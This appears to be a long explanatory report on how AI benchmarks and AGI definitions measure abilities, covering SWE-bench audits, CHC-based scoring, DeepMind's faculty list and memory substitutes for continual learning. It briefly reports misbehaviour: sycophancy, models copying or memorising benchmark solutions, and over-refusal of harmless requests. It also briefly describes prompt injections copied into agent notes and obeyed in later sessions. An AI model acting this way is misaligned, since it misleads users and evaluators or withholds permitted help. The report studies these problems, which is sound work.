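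In the example, the measurement stays accurate however hard the worker pursues it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of sycophancy, where a chat model puts agreeing with its users ahead of telling them the truth. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. In such cases, even the ability the test was supposed to measure may not improve.

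### Tests that measure something else

A developer worried about neglecting an ability might adopt a test named after it. This helps only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures that ability. Raji and colleagues objected in 2021 to benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. Even a benchmark with a general name covers only some tasks.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how benchmark designers deal with validity. They called for better practice and published a checklist for new benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for validity problems in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too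 much on how the models formatted their answers.

They reasoned that two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and that tests of different abilities should agree less. This often didn't hold for the capability benchmarks. For instance, knowledge tests and reasoning tests agreed with each other about as well as tests of a single ability did.

Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. A shared format had about twice as large an effect on agreement between two tests as a shared subject.

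They also examined individual benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet this accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A company that improves its model's reasoning could therefore appear to have reduced the model's bias.

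The correlations may also arise because better models have more of both knowledge and reasoning, even if these are separate abilities. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of overall ability, so their results don't rule this out. They also excluded tests that require human graders or more than one turn of conversation, to keep scoring automatic and limit the computing needed. Their study therefore provides little evidence about the collaborative abilities that concern Kulveit and colleagues.

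### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of an issue and the code as it was before programmers resolved it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds if the changed program passes all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the original SWE-bench as a test of whether models can solve real-world software issues. The Verified score became a standard part of model announcements, and OpenAI used it to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

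OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description never mentioned that name. In another, the tests covered two issues beyond the one described.

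OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test problems or their solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a particular parameter, which the tests required but the description did not.

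A benchmark score can be too low because the tests are strict, or too high because the model has memorised solutions. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accepted wrong answers.

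OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Over eight months, the leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3%. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of those tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%, and the faults it found included tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

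A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the model's passes were on broken tasks. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a capable model can sometimes guess what a vague description means. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

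OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so outside audits are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks that could be passed too easily.

Even with perfect tests, these benchmarks would leave out part of a programmer's job. OpenAI notes that a project's maintainers and contributors often discussed the original issues at length. The benchmark keeps the issue and the final code but removes the conversation. A programmer would ask what a vague request meant, but a model taking the test has nobody to ask, so a developer who wants a higher score has no reason to teach it to.

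### Why training favours answers a computer can check

The cost of scoring matters even more in reinforcement learning, because every attempt needs a score. If a developer sets 1,000 problems and the model attempts each one 64 times, there are 64,000 attempts to grade. A program can grade math attempts by comparing each final answer with the known one, and coding attempts by running tests. At one second per attempt, one computer would finish in about 18 hours. If the attempts were draft leases and a lawyer spent 20 minutes on each, the grading would take more than 21,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

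The scores also have to be right, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common even if it scores well only because of a fault in the grader. Checking answers against a known number leaves relatively little room for such faults. Grading code is less reliable than it looks, as the SWE-bench audits show. Training a model on tasks with similar faults would penalise some correct fixes and reward some incomplete ones.

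Other abilities take too long to score. A developer might not learn for months whether an assistant had picked up a firm's habits. By then, the assistant would have taken thousands of steps, and it would be hard to tell which of them had led to the result.

One way around these problems is to have a language model grade the work. It can read a draft lease in seconds but can be wrong about which draft is better. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by language models resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. They do not identify the cause, but the grades may reflect something besides the ability being tested, such as style, in which case a model trained on them might learn the style.

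Developers concentrate on mathematics and code partly because answers are easy to check, though this is probably not the only reason. Companies also pay for programming help, so developers would have worked on coding anyway. But easy checking helps explain why training can improve these skills faster than others that customers would also pay for.

### Does continual learning need a better test?

In July 2026, Nguyen of Google DeepMind suggested that AI systems may still be unable to learn continually over long periods partly because there are no strong benchmarks for it. He says this in one cautious sentence and offers no evidence, but it fits his account of how benchmarks help researchers compare methods directly, refine those that raise the score and discard the rest. Without a strong benchmark, a laboratory that develops a better method for continual learning has no equally convincing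 way to show that it works.

A good test would be difficult to build and would cost far more than marking an exam. It would have to give each system the same long series of experiences, check whether earlier ones helped with later ones, and then retest old skills to see what the system had forgotten. Its designers would also have to distinguish learning from looking things up in saved notes, or decide that the difference doesn't matter.

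However, the main obstacle may be technical. Nguyen notes that neural networks predictably forget old knowledge when they train on new data. Researchers can observe this without a new benchmark, but observing it has not led to a solution. His suggestion would gain support if progress sped up after somebody introduced a strong benchmark, provided that the rising scores meant more than they did on SWE-bench Pro.

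### Six traps in the goal of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal that these tests are supposed to serve. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
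- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to experiments whose claims nobody can properly test.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** people present political, social or ethical choices as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit.
- **Generality debt:** people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off important decisions about it.
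- **Normalized exclusion:** researchers set goals without the communities and disciplines that ought to help choose them.

Neglected abilities are most closely connected with the goal lottery and generality debt. One example of a goal lottery is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which continues because it brings money and prestige, even though the scores are a poor guide to how models perform in use. Another is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under a profit-based definition, a system could qualify as AGI even if it lacked abilities that nobody pays for.

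Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that researchers neglected the kind of neural networks that AI now depends on for decades, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which applied rules that people had written by hand. This shows that a field can neglect a good approach for bad reasons. But the neglect ended, so the example is better evidence of long delay than of permanent omission. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not measure how much research funding each approach gets today.

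Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including performing many tasks chosen in advance, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A system can be general in one of these senses and not in another. They also cite Saxon and colleagues, who argue that supposedly holistic benchmarks are usually collections of unrelated tasks.

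Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a co-author, explained the idea to Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*. She said developers train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction, pictures of cats and much else, and call the mixture general without examining it. In her view, generality is "a function of many different" components, and developers who don't examine them can't reasonably predict how a system will behave. By this argument, a developer who assumes that generality includes lasting memory may never check whether it does.

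Developers could answer that they leave the components of general intelligence unspecified on purpose, because broad training produces useful abilities that nobody would have thought to list. If so, leaving them unspecified may do little harm, but developers would still have to test for the abilities to know whether training had produced them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and approaches, and more people involved in choosing them. Specific goals alone could make matters worse if they are deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. Variety protects better, because an idea that lowers the score on one goal may raise it on another.

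### What a shared goal or a new test can achieve

The usual reply is that a shared goal coordinates work. If researchers who study memory, planning and vision separately all want to build one general system, they have a reason to make their results fit together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong consensus may be crucial in some situations, such as the response to climate change, but deny that AI research should start by assuming it needs consensus. They prefer dropping AGI as a goal to defining it better, but say they can't rule out that better definitions would avoid the traps.

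Dropping the goal of AGI might not help neglected abilities much. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the problems described in the paper's section on bad science all exist independently of AGI. A company that wanted only to sell the best coding assistant would also have less reason to look for missing abilities than one that wanted to build a general intelligence.

Defenders of current practice also argue that once somebody names a gap, a test and money soon follow. Tests for over-refusal are a good example. Safety benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score very well. Researchers therefore built separate benchmarks to detect models that refuse harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal, so the new tests detected a failure that the old ones had missed.

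Kulveit and colleagues hope for something similar with collaboration. They propose a test that compares how well programmers alone, an AI system alone, and the two together resolve real software issues. They expect that a strong benchmark of this kind would itself give developers a reason to improve teamwork. This prediction fits Sutskever's account of companies modelling their training problems on the tests they want to do well on.

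However, over-refusal was an easy gap to fill because testers can check for it with single questions. A test of a year's learning would cost much more, so a good one may not appear nearly as quickly after someone points out that gap.

The effort model can show how much a good test could achieve. If the employer finds a way to measure the second task and pays a bonus of 3 for each unit of either task, the worker does 6 units of each, compared with 8 and 2 when only the first task earned a bonus. The value to the employer rises from 36 to 54, and the work is no more burdensome to her than before. But the score on the first task falls from 8 to 6, which a company that competes on that score might not accept.

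However, if the new test is named after the second task but measures the first again, the worker earns two bonuses for the same work, a total of 6 per unit, and does 12 units of the first task and none of the second. The neglected ability would disappear while the score meant to measure it went up.

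## Measuring which abilities are present

To show that a system lacks an ability, a tester needs a task that the system can't complete using its other abilities. For example, a lawyer could correct an AI assistant's draft of a lease on Monday, close the session, and ask for a similar lease on Tuesday without mentioning the correction. As a control, she could make the same request with the correction pasted in. If the assistant gets the lease right only when the correction is pasted in, it can draft the lease but didn't remember the correction.

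Repeating this for every ability produces a cognitive profile, which lists a system's score for each ability instead of one total. The tester first needs a list of abilities, and two recent proposals base their lists on research into human minds.

### How psychologists arrived at a list

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a series of shapes. The middle level contains a smaller number of broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and the top level is general intelligence.

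The evidence for these levels comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. Suppose a large group takes tests of vocabulary, history, number series and shape puzzles. The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. In this invented example, vocabulary and history correlate at 0.64, as do number series and shape puzzles, but every other pair correlates at 0.32.

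A single factor can't produce that pattern, but two can. If each test correlates with its own factor at 0.8, which is called its loading, then

correlation between two tests = loading × loading × correlation between their factors

If each test correlates at 0.8 with the factor it measures, two tests of the same factor correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two tests of different factors correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 if the factors correlate at 0.5. A psychologist might name one factor "knowledge" and the other "reasoning", and explain the correlation between them by a general factor above both. The psychologist chooses these names rather than deriving them from the calculation, which can find only factors that the chosen tests cover.

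Carroll applied this method to more than 460 existing sets of test scores for his book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and notes that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests moved towards CHC-based designs in the late 1990s and 2000s. However, Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper. Tests designed around a theory also tend to produce scores that fit it, so scores from these tests are weaker evidence for CHC theory than Carroll's older data.

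Among the theory's founders, Carroll believed in a general factor at the top level, but Horn did not. Psychologists including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who published a critique of the theory in 2019, think the general factor accounts for so much of the variation in scores that some broad abilities are hard to measure separately.

Factor analysis also explains only the differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor. For example, almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can remember that morning's breakfast. A list of abilities based on factor analysis could therefore leave out something that all healthy people have and a machine lacks.

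### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to build a score for AI systems. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, which corresponds to a score of 100%. The score covers ten abilities, which are adapted from the theory's broad abilities and worth 10 points each. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

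| Ability | Sub-tests (points available) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense (2), science (2), social science (2), history (2), culture (2) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters (1), reading (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic (2), algebra (2), geometry (2), probability (2), calculus (2) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction (2), induction (4), theory of mind (2), planning (1), adaptation (1) | 0 | 7 |
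| Working memory | Text (2), sound (2), vision (4), combinations of these (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4), meaning (3), exact wording or layout (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding invented answers (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generation (3), reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds (1), speech recognition (4), voice (3), rhythm (1), music (1) | 0 | 6 |
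| Speed | Ten timed tasks (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In a question on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In the adaptation test, the system must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when it is told only whether each choice was right. The correct answer to a retrieval question about Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign is that he never fought there.

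The tests of long-term memory storage closely resemble the lawyer's experiment. A system must summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before, format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week, or apply a user's preferences and corrections over time without a reminder. Neither model earned any of the 10 points.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of these points came from visual and auditory processing, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored had no visual or auditory abilities. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

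A score of zero can mean that an ability is weak rather than absent. GPT-5 received none of the four points for avoiding invented answers, yet *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it invented answers to a little over 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific factual questions. It also received no points for visual reasoning, but scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark where people average 88.9%. The zero for memory storage is better evidence of a missing ability, because using GPT-5 does not change its weights.

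Graders decide whether a system can do each kind of task, using the best tests available rather than a fixed set of questions. They reword questions in case the system has trained on them. This makes it harder to raise the score by training a system for the test, but two graders may reach different totals, and the published totals don't include a margin of error.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced both models. On 19 August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can apply the method, so other people may have scored newer systems.

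### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's alternative. They argue that earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people rigorously enough. One co-author is Shane Legg, whose formal definition of intelligence doesn't list abilities.

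Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing an error. Executive functions direct behaviour towards a goal, for instance by planning or suppressing a habit. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once. The researchers hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

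The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
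3. Testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 people take the memory tasks and the system does better than 700 of them, it is at the 70th percentile for memory.

This gives the scores a clearer meaning than points do. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. Many ordinary people would not meet the second standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten, though the true proportion would be higher because human abilities tend to go together.

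Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems and do not score a real one. They say existing benchmarks aren't good enough, partly because many are public and few cover learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, therefore held a contest to find new tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for benchmarks of those four faculties and of executive functions, with results due on 1 June 2026. GAUGE, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, won one of the four grand prizes. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, says the winners tested eight models from four families on mathematics, logic and facts, but gives no scores.

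*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News claimed another winning benchmark was AI-generated. Even if they were right, that wouldn't show whether the benchmark works.

The contest produced tests but did not compare any system with humans across all ten faculties. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced another Google test, with 544 prompts, and another Kaggle contest. Its subject is the reliability of language models, which is not specific to any one faculty.

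### Where the two lists differ

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Separate ability | Part of memory |
| Mathematics | Separate ability | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | Separate ability | Executive function |
| Acquiring and keeping new information | One ability, long-term memory storage | Two faculties, learning and memory |
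| Attention | Part of reasoning | Separate faculty |
| Knowing when one may be wrong | Partly tested through invented answers | Part of metacognition |
| Social understanding | Spread across several abilities | Separate faculty |
| Speed | Separate ability | Measured alongside the faculties |

Separating learning from memory helps diagnose the legal assistant's problem. It has failed to learn if it ignores the lawyer's correction even on Monday, but if it follows the correction all Monday and loses it overnight, the failure is in memory. Burnell and colleagues also include forgetting outdated information, which the assistant would need to do when the firm changed its drafting rules, and remembering to do something later when a cue arises.

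Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. Their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures. Burnell and colleagues count control of a body as part of generation, but don't cover touch or smell in detail. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They don't treat creativity as a separate faculty because its quality is hard to judge objectively.

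So an ability could be missing from one profile because it was placed under another heading or wasn't tested. For example, a system that judged its own progress poorly while studying would show a weakness on Google DeepMind's list, but the other list has no separate entry for that ability.

### How hard are the gaps to fill?

A profile shows where a system is weak, but not whether the weakness will last. Khoja and Hiscott tried to estimate this in an October 2025 article. Khoja had co-written the ten-ability definition and Dan Hendrycks contributed to the article, so it isn't an independent assessment. Khoja and Hiscott sorted advances into three sizes: business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" such as the pretrained transformers behind today's language models.

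| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance expected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Spatial benchmark: GPT-4o 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8%, people 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| Intuitive physics | Best models barely above chance at spotting impossible videos | Ordinary engineering |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Models weak on visual puzzles, much better on text versions | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest AI companies | Ordinary engineering |
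| Speed | Fast with text, slow with some images, sounds and computer tasks | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | Spatial navigation benchmark: GPT-4o 38.8%, GPT-5 59.7% | Ordinary engineering |
| Invented answers | Anthropic's Claude models much better than GPT-5, close to people | Ordinary engineering |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both at zero | Standard breakthrough |

They expected no gap to require a paradigm shift. GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100, and their sorting leaves about 32 of those points to ordinary engineering and 10 to a breakthrough in continual learning. (The remaining point was for knowledge of culture, which they don't discuss.)

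Their reasons vary in strength. For visual reasoning, they had a large improvement between two models a year apart. For intuitive physics, they had no such trend, so they relied on the expectation that progress elsewhere would help, though they acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun think it may need a more fundamental advance. Their explanation for hearing supports the worry about narrow focus. They suggest that the large companies lagged behind because audio was not a priority, rather than because nobody knew how to improve it.

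Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no points for long-term memory storage and full marks on everything else would score 90%, so a model needs more than half the storage points to pass 95%. The forecast therefore depends on storage, the gap that Khoja and Hiscott considered most uncertain.

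The 2026 evidence is clearest for reasoning puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models were still below human level. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. In the foundation's newer ARC-AGI-3, systems have to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When it was released in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% on one with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. These rapid gains are consistent with the prediction that reasoning gaps would close without a paradigm shift, though the scores don't show how large an advance produced them.

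Continual learning looks much less settled. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). In July, Nguyen, also of Google DeepMind, still treated long-term continual learning as a possible gap. Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away, between 2031 and 2034. That is later than Khoja's estimate, but Hassabis also expects AGI to show "true creativity", so the two forecasts concern different achievements.

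The 2025 figures for vision, hearing, speed, working memory and invented answers come from models that developers have since replaced, so they can't show whether Khoja and Hiscott's predictions for those abilities are coming true. Checking the predictions would require running the same tests on current systems.

### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists checked their tests on people, and a machine may pass or fail the same test for a different reason. People struggle to repeat a long list of digits because they can hold only a few in mind, but a language model has the whole list in its input while it answers. GPT-4 earned both points for working memory in text, but that doesn't mean it overcame the memory limit that makes the test informative about people.

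A failure can also be misleading. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received verbal descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. Someone who saw only the picture scores would conclude that the models reasoned badly, when much of the trouble was in seeing the puzzles. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format affects agreement between benchmarks more than a shared subject does, which suggests that this problem is common. Varying the format, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would help expose it.

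One weakness can also lower several scores. All six points that GPT-5 lost on working memory were for tasks involving sound, images or both. It lost another ten points on visual and auditory processing, so at least 16 of its 43 missing points came from tasks that required seeing or hearing. Some of the reasoning and speed tests also required these abilities. GPT-5 may therefore have had fewer separate deficiencies than low scores.

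Success on a sub-test can also show less than the sub-test's name implies. GPT-5 earned the full point for planning, where a sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip around the available flights. But Hassabis said in February 2026 that AI systems needed to get better at planning over long periods. Both can be true because a trip puzzle takes minutes, far less time than a legal case that lasts years.

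The total score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10% to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 90% if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, and 27% if only the three memory abilities did. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, because a system with a high total can still be severely limited by a zero in one ability.

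Burnell and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking what a system can do, not how it does it. An assistant that correctly applies last month's corrections passes, whether or not its memory resembles a person's. But testers still need evidence that the score predicts performance outside the test. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have yet to establish how weaknesses in each faculty affect practical work. Researchers could test this for memory by giving the same month of legal work to systems that differ only in memory, then checking whether those with lower memory scores repeat more of their mistakes.

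## How strong abilities hide missing ones

Compensation is the use of a strong ability to do the work of a weak or missing one. For example, the lawyer's assistant has no lasting memory, but it reads quickly and follows instructions well. Its developer could save her corrections in a file and have the model read the file every morning. The assistant could then avoid repeating its mistakes, much as if it remembered the corrections.

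Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for the use of an AI system's strong abilities to make up for missing ones. They warn that this can create a brittle illusion of general ability, and that people who mistake the illusion for actual general ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive. Their main example is continual learning. The model's weights no longer change, so the software around it (the harness) has to supply as text what the model would otherwise have learned.

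### Four substitutes for lasting memory

The simplest substitute is for the harness to put the full record of past work in the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. But the computation grows much faster than the record, because a standard transformer compares each new word with every earlier one (strictly, it compares tokens, which are words or pieces of words). A record of 1,000 words takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 words takes about 50 million.

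The record also keeps growing. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) notes that if the harness adds every new lesson to the record, the text the model reads for each task grows in proportion to the number of lessons. If each task adds a 200-word lesson, then after 1,000 tasks the model has to read 200,000 words before it starts the next one, and it has already read about 100 million words of lessons. If the harness had fetched only the five most relevant lessons each time, that total would have been about 1 million.

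Old material can also interfere with new material. If the lawyer asks for six months' notice in March and changes this to three in June, both instructions are in the record, perhaps hundreds of pages apart, and the model has to work out which applies every time it drafts a lease. Hendrycks and colleagues say that very long contexts can overload a model's attention, and that the method breaks down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

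Retrieval keeps the context short by fetching only what seems relevant. The software splits stored documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the current request, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the context. This works well when the assistant needs to know what the firm agreed about a particular lease, but less well when the useful experience doesn't resemble the request. If the lawyer has softened the wording of forty different drafts, for example, no single passage records that she dislikes harsh language.

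Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval hides two weaknesses in AI models. The models can't reliably recall facts they learned in training, and they have no memory of their own experience. Looking facts up makes the unreliable recall less serious, but in the researchers' view it can't replace a memory that lets a model keep learning.

With saved notes, the model selects what to keep from each session. Anything it didn't identify as important is lost, and a mistaken note can cause errors until somebody corrects the file. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) also describes a security risk from prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to manipulate the model. The danger would normally end with the session, but an assistant may copy the instructions into its notes and follow them in later sessions.

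When a long session fills the context window, the harness can have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. Each summary leaves out details that seemed unimportant at the time. If each summary kept 90% of the remaining details that would matter later, about 35% would remain after ten summaries.

### How much a frozen model can gain from stored lessons

Stored lessons can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that stores skills, meaning reusable instructions for doing something. Given a task, it retrieves a relevant skill, uses the frozen model to carry it out, and then revises the skill in light of the result. The probability that such a system takes a particular action is

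P(action) = Σ P(retrieving lesson c) × P(action, given lesson c)

where the sum runs over the lessons it might retrieve. Only the second probability depends on the model's weights. Suppose the assistant gets a clause right 10% of the time without the lawyer's correction and 95% of the time with it. If the software finds the correction in 80% of cases, the assistant's success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%. It has improved from 10% to 78% without any change to its weights.

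But if the clause required a kind of reasoning that the model did badly, it might succeed only 15% of the time even with the correction in front of it. By the same formula, perfect retrieval could not then raise the success rate above 15%, and the developer would need a better lesson or a better model.

Much recent work tries to write better lessons. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent that writes its skills as code and saves them in a library. Because each skill is separate, learning a new one doesn't damage the old ones. The survey also covers MemoryBank, which reinforces important memories and lets redundant ones fade. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) presents a system that turns recurring episodes into skills with conditions attached. The outcome of each task then changes how much influence the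 retrieved facts and skills have in future. For the law firm, such a system might turn forty softened drafts into one rule about tone and specify which clients it applies to.

Lessons like these may help once without lasting. *Learning on the Job* (2026) says that earlier work on skill files relied on language models or held-out validation tasks to judge success, and reported success on single attempts. Its experiment uses tasks that a fixed rule can grade, and compares two kinds of feedback that ordinary use might provide on those same tasks. It also directly measures how well the agent keeps its gains and how often it slips back. The lawyer would need the same measurement, since an assistant that learned a rule in May and broke it in July would be of little use to her.

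### Why a notebook may not be enough

Defenders of stored notes can point out that people use them too. A lawyer keeps files, checks precedents and writes reminders instead of memorising every lease she has drafted, and nobody concludes that she can't learn. Notes also have advantages over memory. *Decoupling Memory from Context* says that people can inspect and edit a text memory and transfer it to other agents. If a client asked the lawyer's firm to delete all its information about them, the firm could delete a file far more easily than remove the same information from a network's weights.

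However, the lawyer also changes as she works. After a hundred leases, she notices problems she would have missed in her first year, and she could do so without her files. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* treats this as the central difference between her and a model with notes. It argues that notes can improve a model's performance but don't change what it can do without them, because every session starts from the same weights. It compares the notes to a memo, which preserves information but doesn't change its reader's abilities.

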